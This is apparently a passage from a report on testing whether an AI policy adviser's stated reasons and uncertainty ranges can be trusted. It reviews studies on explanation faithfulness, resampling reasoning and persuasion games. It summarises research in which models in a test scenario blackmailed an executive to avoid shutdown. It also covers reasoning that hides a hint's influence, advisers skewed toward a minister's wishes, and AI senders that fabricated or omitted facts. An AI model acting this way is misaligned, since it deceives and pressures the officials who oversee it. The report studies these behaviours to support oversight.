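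The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, whereas Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance. The tasks may explain part of the difference. Changing a few words such as "terrible" can reverse the verdict on a film, but no word marks the point at which a model starts predicting a high income.

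These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the text the models had altered, not how far each edit was from the true boundary. They also tested none of the leading models of 2026. Their results give some reason to expect better answers from larger models, but no reason to trust a particular answer without testing it.

When asked to identify the key reasons for a judgment before editing the text, the models made smaller edits that more closely matched the passages people had marked as important. However, these edits were not consistently better at reversing the judgment. An explanation can therefore look more convincing without being a better guide to the model's behaviour.

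### Whether the stated reasons drive the answer

Most advisers give reasons without being asked. An official could use those reasons as a list of what to check, as long as those reasons produced the recommendation.

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested this on 150 questions in the style of American medical licensing exams. Each question described a patient and offered five answers. Six models chose an answer and listed the clinical concepts behind it, such as "cardiac anomalies". The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts.

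The other 76.7% may still have played a part. If a heart defect and a cleft palate both point to the same syndrome, deleting either one may leave the answer unchanged even though the model used both. Similarly, if a law and a positive net benefit are each sufficient reason for a ministry to buy, deleting one of them would not change the recommendation.

The figure could also be too high. When the researchers asked the unaltered questions ten times each, the models' average consistency ranged from 73% to 96%. Some answers that changed after a deletion might therefore have changed without it, and Bolla and colleagues did not subtract this background rate. In their worked example, two of the three concepts counted as necessary were "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism". Neither term appears in the printed case description, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted.

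The missing baseline weakens the paper's most striking finding. Deletions changed the answer for 39.8% of the concepts behind wrong answers but only 21.2% of those behind right ones, and deletions had less effect when a model answered more consistently. Bolla and colleagues suggest that right answers can come from shortcuts that the model then presents in clinical language. But an answer that varies from run to run will also change more often after a deletion, even if the deleted concept had no influence.

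#### Training models to disclose influences

Developers might be able to train models to give more accurate reasons. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried this with two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

In one of their examples, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say why. It chooses "to be helpful". When the researchers insert one word, so that Jordan "secretly" stays late, the model might choose "to take credit". A faithful explanation should mention the word if it changed the answer and leave it out otherwise. Other questions contained a hint instead, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Training rewarded the models for mentioning an influence that had changed the answer or leaving out one that hadn't.

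The researchers measured the correlation between real influence and disclosure, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. It was close to 0 before training and rose afterwards to 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen on hints, and to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen on inserted words. On question sets left out of training, the highest correlation was 0.691. Half the test cases contained a real influence, so if a model also mentions the insertion half the time, a correlation of 0.664 means it is right in about 83% of cases.

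These gains may not carry over to influences that were absent from training. After training on inserted words, Llama scored only 0.178 on hints, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer. This is a serious limit because a ministry can't list in advance everything that might sway its adviser.

Before training, Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions were influential, and they did not update these labels as the models changed, so part of the improvement in the scores may come from the models' decisions moving towards the old labels. The paper also gives the same pair of scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for a separate experiment in which the models only had to answer yes or no when asked whether a hint had mattered. One of the pairs may be a copying error.

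The models in that separate experiment learned to detect influences but still tended to leave them out of their explanations. An official who suspects that the minister's known wishes affected the advice should therefore ask the AI about them directly, then test its reply by removing the remark about those wishes from the request and seeing whether the advice changes.

### Resampling the reasoning

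Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Resampling* tests which sentences in that reasoning matter, by having the model write the rest again from a chosen point. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used it as follows:

1. Let the model solve a problem once, and divide its reasoning into sentences.
2. Choose a sentence. Keep everything before it, delete it and everything after it, and have the model continue 100 times. Record the final answers.
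3. Restore the sentence and have the model continue from there 100 times.
4. Discard the runs from step 2 in which the model replaced the sentence with one that meant much the same. They can't show what happens without it.
5. Compare the answers from the remaining runs with those from step 3. The more they differ, the more the sentence mattered.

The researchers measured the difference with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same proportions. Suppose an adviser recommends buying in 90% of the runs that keep a sentence. If it recommends buying in 50% of the runs that replace the sentence, the divergence is 0.51 (using natural logarithms). If it recommends buying in 88% of those runs, the divergence is 0.002.

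In one of their problems, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It started with a quick but wrong method, multiplying five digits by four to get 20. In sentence 13, it switched to converting the number to decimal and then to binary, which led to the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. An older method, which makes the model answer immediately after each sentence, did not detect the rise because the model had not done the conversion by then.

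Sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work generally mattered more than those that recalled facts or did arithmetic. If this holds for policy advice, "I will estimate the chance from the past 20 years of shortages" might matter more than the multiplication that follows it. But the main results come from one model with 14 billion parameters and ten maths problems, so this only suggests where to look.

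#### Deleted ideas that come back

Deleting a sentence doesn't necessarily remove its idea, because the model may write the same thing a few sentences later. The answer then stays the same, and the idea looks unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) deleted the idea again each time it returned and counted how many deletions it took before the idea stopped returning, a number they call its *resilience*. They then measured the idea's effect using only runs in which it never reappeared.

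They applied this to a test scenario in which an AI system reads company emails and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Four models sometimes responded with blackmail, and their reasoning included statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Such statements disappeared after about one to four deletions, and removing them hardly changed how the models responded (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003), although a reader would naturally take them as the motive. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had a larger effect. Simple resampling had missed this difference because it gave all types of sentence similar importance.

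Macar and colleagues' result shows that a prominent stated reason can have very little effect on the outcome. Their method examines only text and behaviour, so they don't claim to have ruled out a role for self-preservation inside the models.

An AI's reasoning can also fail to mention an influence. In another experiment, the researchers told a model that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which this hint made the model more likely to choose that answer. For each question, they picked a piece of the model's reasoning that never mentioned the professor, and gave its opening sentences to the same model without the hint. The more sentences they included, the more often the model chose the professor's answer. The increase was usually gradual, because the hint had slightly biased many steps of the reasoning.

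A minister's wishes could affect advice in the same way. An official who searched the reasoning for the minister's influence might find nothing wrong with any single sentence.

Resampling takes a lot of computation. The reasoning in the maths study averaged 144 sentences, so 100 continuations from each sentence would require about 14,400 runs for a single answer. It also requires restarting the model partway through its reasoning, which an official can't do in an ordinary chat window.

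### Changing a premise and asking again

Officials can run a simpler test from outside, because it only requires them to change the request:

1. Write the request in full and ask for one of three answers: buy, don't buy or uncertain.
2. Submit it many times without changes, each time in a fresh context. The adviser might otherwise repeat an earlier answer because it can still see it.
3. Change one premise wherever it appears, along with any figure calculated from it, and submit this version the same number of times.
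4. Reword the original request without changing any facts, and submit that version as well.
5. Compare how often each version produces something other than "buy".

The answers might look like this, with 40 runs of each version. The figures are invented:

| Version of the request | Runs that don't recommend buying |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 (15%) |
| Same facts, different wording | 13 (32.5%) |
| Supplier's founding year changed | 8 (20%) |
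| Chance of a shortage cut from 0.30 to 0.15 | 12 (30%) |
| Loss cut from 1,000 to 800 | 31 (77.5%) |
| Price raised from 120 to 500 | 37 (92.5%) |

The recommendation fails in one run out of five when the founding year is changed, and almost as often when the request is unchanged. The difference is only two runs and could easily be chance, but an official who tested only the changed year would not see this and might conclude that the year matters. To detect a true difference of this size reliably, the official would need about 900 runs of each version.

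Halving the chance of a shortage raises the failures from 15% to 30%, but rewording the request has just as large an effect, so there is no good evidence that the adviser is responding to the number itself. Changing the loss or the price has a far larger effect than repeating or rewording the request.

The official should also read the reasons given in step 3. If the adviser still describes the reserve as cheap when the price is 500, it probably isn't using the new price. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) includes a similar test in its design for a system that sorts money-laundering alerts, evaluated on synthetic data. The test checks whether the system's explanation changes with the facts, and in particular whether it still cites evidence that has been removed.

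### Advice that changes when the facts do not

The rewording row in the invented table is plausible. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 240 high-stakes decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. They described the same probability either as a gain, such as a 60% chance of success, or as a loss, such as a 40% chance of not succeeding. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain.

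The answer differed between the two descriptions in 32.4% of cases overall, ranging from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain", and direct reversals between yes and no made up only 0.63% of cases. In the most common change, the model answered "uncertain" when the researchers described a gain and "no" when they described a loss. A ministry that recorded only "buy" and "don't buy" would have missed almost all of these changes.

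Three of the models also answered a smaller set of questions in more conversational wording, several times each. Their answers differed in 7.12% of comparisons when the wording was repeated and in 34.32% when it switched between gain and loss. Suppose the ministry changes a premise and the adviser's answer changes in 30% of runs. Compared with 34%, this is no evidence that the premise matters, because a change of wording alone could have changed the answer as often, even though it looks like strong evidence compared with 7%.

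Zhang and colleagues found that stating both probabilities reduced the changes from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same rate as when a question was repeated in identical words. Instructing the models to look past the wording and use the underlying probabilities only reduced the rate to 22.8%. The ministry should therefore write "a 30% chance of a shortage and a 70% chance of no shortage" in every version of its request. Zhang and colleagues note that this makes the advice more consistent but not necessarily better.

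Rewording also affects medical advice. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, rewrote clinical cases to change or remove the patient's gender, make the description more colourful or make the patient sound less certain. Five models and ten doctors decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral.

A rewrite can accidentally change something medically important, so the researchers also looked separately at cases in which the majority opinion of the doctors stayed the same. On these, the models' accuracy fell by between 1.3 and 14.2 percentage points, depending on the model, while the doctors' accuracy rose by 0.8:

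| Model | Change in accuracy after rewriting, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The comparison with doctors is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had selected the cases on which doctors' decisions were stable. The models' losses still show that advice can get worse when a rewrite gives most doctors no reason to decide differently. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no decision doesn't prove that two descriptions are medically equivalent. The models are fairly old, so the exact losses may not apply to current ones, but a ministry can measure its own adviser's sensitivity to wording in the same way.

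### The adviser's behaviour and the best option

Even a carefully controlled test measures only how the adviser responds when a premise changes. The ministry needs to know whether the change would make another option best. The adviser can change its recommendation when the best option stays the same, or keep it when another option becomes best.

*The adviser changes its recommendation when it should not.* In the invented results, the adviser usually stops recommending the purchase when the loss from a shortage falls from 1,000 to 800. But buying is still best at 800, with a net benefit of +24. An official who used the adviser's behaviour to choose which premises to check would waste time on a study of past losses.

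When the chance of a shortage is 0.15, the net benefit is 0.15 × 1,000 × 0.60 − 120 = −30, so the adviser should change its recommendation and tell the ministry not to buy. It still recommends buying in 70% of runs. An official who relied on the adviser's behaviour would conclude that the chance of a shortage hardly matters and might never check it, although it has the highest information value of the four inputs.

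The two agree about the price, since buying at 500 is a mistake and the adviser hardly ever recommends it. But the official has to do the calculation to know that they agree.

The outside test also can't reveal a premise that isn't in the request, such as the medicine's shelf life, because there is no figure to change.

The test can show whether the adviser responds sensibly to facts. If the adviser keeps recommending the purchase whatever the price, it has given no evidence that the purchase is worth the price. The ministry should then give the adviser's recommendation little weight and return to the calculation.

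### What self-reports are good for

The adviser's own account of what mattered is still an easy source of premises to test. The official can ask, "What would have to be true for this to be a bad purchase?" If the adviser mentions that the medicine might expire, the official can ring the manufacturer to check its shelf life, whether or not shelf life influenced the recommendation.

Differences in the concepts that models cite can help the official find more premises. Bolla and colleagues found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. Some of that gap may come from different names for the same concept, but a second model will probably add premises that the first one left out. Asking the same model several times may also add premises, since the concepts a model cited varied a great deal between runs. The official can combine the lists, delete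 duplicates and use the formula to decide which premises to check. The combined list could still be incomplete, because models often omit important assumptions.

A self-generated counterfactual can also help locate the point at which the adviser's recommendation changes. Models are better at naming a change that reverses a recommendation than at naming the smallest such change, so the official should ask for any change that would reverse it, confirm the answer in fresh contexts, and then narrow the range. Suppose the adviser recommends buying when the chance of a shortage is 30% but says it would advise against buying at 5%, and repeated runs confirm this. The official could then try midpoints, as in the search for a flip value, and might find that the recommendation changes somewhere between 8% and 11%.

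The flip value from the formula is 20%, so between about 11% and 20% the adviser recommends a purchase that the formula does not justify. The official should ask the adviser why and check the reply. The adviser may have misread the price or may be counting a benefit that the formula leaves out.

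## When the adviser influences what gets checked

An official who needs a plausible range for each input will often ask the adviser, so the adviser influences which of its own claims anyone checks.

### How a range can hide the best check

Suppose the adviser estimates the price at 120 and says it is between 110 and 130. The net benefit of buying is +70 at a price of 110 and +50 at 130. Buying is best either way, so the calculated value of learning the price (its EVPPI) is zero, and officials see no reason to ring the supplier. But there is still a 5% chance that the price is 500, so learning the price is actually worth 16 million euros.

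The estimate of 120 is the correct average of the possible prices, so the range alone makes checking the price look worthless. Because the range makes the price seem settled, the supply-chain study looks like the best use of time, and the ministry would spend ten days on a study worth 6 and skip half a day of calls worth 16.

If the adviser gave narrow ranges for all four inputs, almost no checking would remain. Suppose it gives two equally likely values for each: 0.25 or 0.35 for the chance of a shortage, 900 or 1,100 for the loss, 0.55 or 0.65 for the share prevented, and 110 or 130 for the price. The averages haven't changed, so the net benefit is still +60. But buying is now a mistake in only one of the 16 combinations, where it loses 6.25. The value of learning all four true values falls from 35 to 0.4.

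A range that is too wide wastes effort instead. If the adviser said that a shortage might cause a loss of either 400 or 1,600, learning the loss would appear to be worth 24, although learning it alone is actually worth nothing. Officials might then spend months on hospital records.

### Overconfidence and interest

An adviser with no stake in the purchase could still give the range of 110 to 130, perhaps by extrapolating from past price changes without reading the clause that raises the price to 500. Human experts may also worry about their reputations. Backus and Little (2018) argue in *I Don't Know* that this worry makes even good experts averse to admitting what they don't know. An AI system has no career to protect, but training could have a similar effect if it rewards answers that users like and users prefer confident ones.

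An adviser's ranges may also reflect an interest in the outcome. The company that runs the adviser might earn a commission on the sale, or training might have made the system favour whatever the minister seems to want. The adviser would then tend to give narrow ranges where wide ones would count against buying.

The ministry loses the same 16 either way, but the two causes need different corrections. If the adviser is only overconfident, widening all its ranges helps. If it favours one option, the ministry also has to question the adviser's central estimates and the options it left out.

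Past advice can help tell them apart. Suppose the ministry checks 40 ranges that the adviser gave with 90% confidence against the true values. About four of the true values should lie outside their ranges. If 14 do, the adviser is overconfident. If 13 of those 14 made the recommended option look worse than the range allowed, the adviser's errors also favor that option. Even that wouldn't prove that the adviser has an interest, because a disinterested forecaster can be too optimistic.

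### Letting an interested speaker choose the evidence

Economists have studied speakers who want approval regardless of the facts. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) gives the example of a consultant who benefits if a project goes ahead and a client who can verify only some of the consultant's claims.

In their main model, whether a request deserves acceptance depends on two aspects. The speaker knows both, but the listener can check only one before accepting or rejecting. The listener commits in advance to a rule for choosing which aspect to check and judging the result, and wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible.

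In one worked case, each aspect has a value between 0 and 1, all combinations are equally likely, and a request deserves acceptance if the two values add up to at least 1. Three possible rules give these results:

| Listener's rule | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Ignore the speaker, check the first aspect and accept if it is at least 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Ask for both values, check one at random and accept if the claims add up to at least 1 and the checked one is true | 1/4 |
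| Let the speaker choose which aspect to show, and accept if it is at least 2/3 | 1/6 |

Letting the speaker choose works best here, but only with a higher bar. A speaker will always show the better aspect, so a bar of 1/2 would accept too many weak requests and raise the error rate back to 1/4. Even the bar of 2/3 wrongly accepts some requests, such as one with values of 0.8 and 0.1, and wrongly rejects others, such as one with 0.6 and 0.6.

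Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can reduce the error below 1/6. Three requests show why some error is unavoidable: a deserving one, (0.6, 0.6), and two undeserving ones, (0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6). If the listener accepts the deserving request after checking its first aspect, a speaker with (0.6, 0.3) can make the same claims and pass. If the listener checks the second aspect instead, a speaker with (0.3, 0.6) can pass. Choosing at random which aspect to check only divides the error between the two undeserving requests.

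Random checking works better in some problems. Suppose there are three aspects, each equally likely to be good or bad, and the listener should accept a request if at least two are good. The listener asks the speaker to name two good aspects and checks one of them at random. This catches a speaker with only one good aspect half the time, so the listener is wrong in 3/16 of cases. Under the best rule without randomness, the listener is wrong in 1/4 of cases.

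#### The same question for the medicine reserve

The ministry's problem is less forgiving than adding two values, because a good price can't make up for a low chance of a shortage. If the ministry knew everything, it would buy only when the chance of a shortage was 0.50 and the price was 100. Suppose it could settle just one of these two facts with certainty:

- If it buys whenever the adviser can show that *either* fact is favourable, it makes the wrong choice 50% of the time.
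- If it picks one of the two facts at random and buys when that fact is favourable, it is wrong 25% of the time.
- If it always checks the chance of a shortage, it is wrong 2.5% of the time.

The adviser could still collect the evidence, as long as the ministry said beforehand that only evidence about the chance of a shortage would count. The decision-maker should therefore decide what evidence would be enough before the adviser offers any. But to choose the right fact to check, the ministry has to know how doubtful each one is. If the adviser supplies the ranges for each fact, they can still lead the ministry to check the wrong one.

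#### When the listener can't commit to a rule

A ministry may announce a rule and then abandon it. Ball and Gao (2025), in *Checking Cheap Talk*, study a buyer who hasn't committed to any rule. A seller knows which attributes of a product are good and says which ones are best, and the buyer then checks one attribute.

If only one of three attributes is good, a buyer who checks one at random will find it a third of the time. If the seller can point to it, the buyer will always find it. The buyer can allow for the seller's influence on what gets checked. Suppose each attribute is equally likely to be good or bad, independently of the others. If a randomly chosen attribute is good, the buyer should expect two of the three to be good. If the seller chose the best attribute and it is good, the buyer should expect only about 1.7. If the seller's best attribute is bad, all three are bad.

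A buyer who understands what the seller is doing can ignore the advice and check at random, so the advice can't leave that buyer worse off than random checking would. But a buyer who treats the seller's chosen example as typical can end up worse off. So an official who asks the adviser which claim to verify should treat it as weak evidence for the recommendation if the claim holds up, and as strong evidence against it if the claim fails.

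#### What people did in the laboratory

In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) had 192 people play a version of Glazer and Rubinstein's game. A sender saw two cards numbered from 1 to 9 and made a claim about both. The receiver saw one card and accepted or rejected. Accepting was right if the cards added up to at least 11, but the sender earned money whenever the receiver accepted.

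Senders told the truth about fewer than 20% of bad hands. Receivers made the right decision 76.7% of the time when senders chose which card to reveal and 78.2% of the time when receivers chose, a difference that was not statistically significant. Receivers gained little from choosing, partly because they checked the higher claim, which was more likely to be false, only about two-thirds of the time.

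Receivers would have done better with a fixed rule of always checking the higher claim and accepting only when it was true, the card was at least 7 and the claimed total was at least 11. Against the messages senders actually sent, this rule would have been right 84.8% of the time. Senders might have adapted to it, but even if they had responded perfectly, it would have been right in about 81.5% of all possible hands.

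In a later version of the study, *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) added a group that could verify nothing and confirmed that evidence helps the receiver. The players in both versions knew the odds of every card, but a ministry rarely knows how likely a contract is to be bad.

### AI persuaders and AI checkers

Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, used AI models as both sender and receiver. The sender received 12 or 24 hidden facts, each a number from 0 to 4, presented as details of a job application, an insurance claim or a used car. It could make claims about any of them and add a short statement. Only half of the facts could be verified at all, and the receiver had a budget of two to eight checks. Each check deducted points and sometimes gave a wrong answer. The receiver then estimated the value of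 every fact.

Receivers earned points for accuracy. Senders earned points when the receiver estimated some facts accurately and others highly, and they paid for each claim they made. If a perfectly reliable check contradicted a claim, the sender lost its whole reward for persuasion in that round. Each pair of models played 90 rounds with 12 facts and 90 with 24. These are the averages, on a scale from −1 to 1:

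| Model | Score as sender | Score as receiver | Receiver's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.46 | −0.09 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

A receiver's *shortfall* is how far it scored below the best receiver in the same round, averaged over the rounds with the sender it did worst against. Even the best receivers had a shortfall of about 0.2.

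Mahmud and colleagues conclude that better senders tend to be worse receivers. Kimi and Gemini fit this pattern, but GPT-4.1 mini was poor in both roles, and five models are too few to establish the pattern. The results do show that a model can be good at one role without being good at the other.

The experiment also varied how much the receiver could verify, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When the receiver could verify nothing and claims were free, the sender made many more false and exaggerated ones. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about anything the sender disclosed, false claims largely disappeared, but the sender left out unfavourable facts. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with this automatic checking and least accurate when it could verify nothing.

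In a further test, the researchers told Grok, as receiver, how often the best receivers had checked each fact, and limited its number of checks. With 24 facts, its average score rose by 6.5%, mainly because it lost fewer points to checking. With 12 facts, the gain was only 0.8%. The test reused the senders' original messages, so it can't show whether senders would have adapted.

This is weak evidence about how often real advisers mislead. Senders were instructed to persuade in order to maximise their score, and GPT-4.1 mini still showed no fabrication or exaggeration. A ministry's adviser has no such instruction, and the ministry has no published list of the adviser's incentives. The receivers were also AI models, and they estimated facts instead of choosing between options, so their scores don't measure the harm from a bad decision. The models were mostly smaller, cheaper versions, and stronger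 ones have since been released.

The change from false claims to omissions is more likely to carry over, because it follows from the incentives and matches what economists would expect. The briefing never mentions the medicine's shelf life, which would be one such omission.

### Sensitivity auditing

*Sensitivity auditing* examines where a model's inputs came from and who chose them, as well as how they affect the result. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, set out seven rules for models that people use to support a policy:

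1. Check whether the model clarifies the issue or merely impresses people.
2. Hunt for assumptions.
3. Look for uncertainty that somebody has understated to make the result look firm.
4. Find the sensitive assumptions before critics do.
5. Be transparent enough for others to reproduce the result.
6. Do the right sums, since a precise answer to the wrong question is no help.
7. Focus on the main question, and vary all the assumptions together.

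The 2017 discussion paper *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* describes the method as also covering motives and power relations. For an AI adviser, this includes asking who operates the system and whether they gain from the purchase.

#### Hidden assumptions

Saltelli and colleagues illustrate assumption hunting with a Dutch estimate that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year, out of a national total of about 110. A later review identified 35 assumptions behind this figure, not all of them stated in the report. Experts ranked the assumption that power lines cause leukaemia at all as the most influential. The government had asked for a calculation that assumed this. The assumptions that mattered most also tended to have the weakest support, and the most problematic ones were in numbers borrowed from other fields.

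An auditor assesses the *pedigree* of each important assumption, meaning how the number was produced and how good the evidence for it is. The auditor first checks assumptions that have a weak pedigree and a strong effect on the result. The adviser's range of 110 to 130 is based on the assumption that the contract fixes the price. The price strongly affects whether to buy, and the assumption's pedigree is weak if the adviser inferred it from the prices of other medicines. In that case, the auditor has an official check the contract, even though the EVPPI calculated from the adviser's range is zero.

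#### Uncertainty that is too small or too large

An assumed range can be very wrong, as it was for the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in the United States. The safety model assumed that water seeped through the rock at 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year. Then investigators found a chlorine isotope from atmospheric nuclear tests at the depth of the store, so water must have travelled down there within decades. The revised rate was about three metres a year, 3,000 times the top of the assumed range. The model had treated the rock as uniform, but a model with cracks would have been more realistic. Varying the seepage rate within the original range could not have exposed this error.

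People also exaggerate uncertainty when it suits them. Saltelli and colleagues cite the tobacco companies, which exaggerated doubts about the harm from smoking. An auditor of the medicine reserve should be as suspicious of a wide range, such as a loss of "400 to 1,600", as of a narrow one, such as a price of "110 to 130", and ask what evidence supports each end. The auditor can also request the range again in a new conversation that doesn't mention the purchase. If the new range differs from the original by more than the usual variation between runs, the recommendation may have influenced the original.

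The case for auditing rests on examples like these, which show mistakes an audit might have caught but not how often audits improve decisions. Audits can also be slow when they include outside experts and affected citizens, as Saltelli and colleagues want. They acknowledge that opponents of a policy can delay it by demanding transparency.

### Ways to reduce the adviser's influence

The easiest remedy is to ignore the adviser's ranges and ask whether each premise could credibly reach its flip value. For the price, that means asking whether it could exceed 180. The economist Edward Leamer, whom Saltelli and colleagues quote, proposes a similar standard, in which a conclusion is sturdy only if it holds across a range of assumptions wide enough to be credible.

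This method still depends on the adviser's other estimates. If the true chance of a shortage is 0.25 instead of 0.30, buying stops being best at a price of 150. Widening all the ranges together creates a different problem, because few recommendations would stay the same. Errors of 10% in all four inputs are enough to change this one, so somebody still has to judge which combinations of errors are credible.

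*Someone other than the adviser can set the ranges.* Ideally, they do so before seeing the adviser's figures, which might influence them. Suppose the ministry's purchasing office finds that one of its last 20 similar contracts cost several times the quoted price. That is a better basis for a 5% estimate than the adviser's assurance, though one in 20 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.1% to 25%. Even at 0.1%, the calls would be worth 320,000 euros, so the ministry can decide to make them without knowing the rate precisely.

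Independent ranges take expert time, so the ministry can't get them for all 80 claims in a briefing. It should get them first for inputs whose flip values seem credible. Experts can be overconfident too, and if they rely on the same report as the adviser, their agreement adds very little evidence.

*A second AI system can argue against the purchase.* This takes minutes, but checking ten objections at half a day each would take five days. A system told to object will also find something to say against a good purchase, so a long or fluent list isn't evidence that the purchase is bad. The system needs the contract as well as the briefing, since it can't find a missing clause in a document that leaves the clause out. The two systems may still make the same mistake if they were trained similarly. A persuasive model isn't necessarily a good checker, so the ministry can test the second system on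 old briefings with known errors before relying on it.

*Some checks can be random.* A random check can test a premise that targeted checks would always skip because a wrong range made it look unimportant. But if the ministry makes four targeted checks on an 80-claim briefing and picks one of the other 76 claims at random, it has only a 1.3% chance of picking the price. Over ten such briefings with the same error, the chance of catching it at least once would be 12%.

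It is more effective to choose at random among the inputs to the formula that look unimportant only because of their ranges. If these are the price, the loss and the share prevented, each has a one-in-three chance of being chosen. Over ten purchases, the ministry would have a 98% chance of checking the price at least once. Each random check replaces a targeted one, so the ministry should give up the least valuable targeted check.

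Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, prove that a listener who checks one randomly chosen dimension of a speaker's information can often learn all of it. But Ball and Gao point out that this result requires a condition that fails in their own model, where the seller only wants the buyer to say yes. A ministry shouldn't expect random checks to make an adviser fully truthful if the adviser has an interest in the purchase.

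Random checks discourage misleading advice only if somebody responds to the results. The senders in the AI experiment lost points when a check exposed them, but a ministry's adviser may lose nothing unless its developer retrains it or the ministry threatens to cancel the contract. Even without such a penalty, the checks are useful because they show how reliable the adviser's ranges are. If 30 of 100 randomly chosen ranges stated with 90% confidence miss the true value, the ministry should widen the adviser's ranges before using them to decide what to check.
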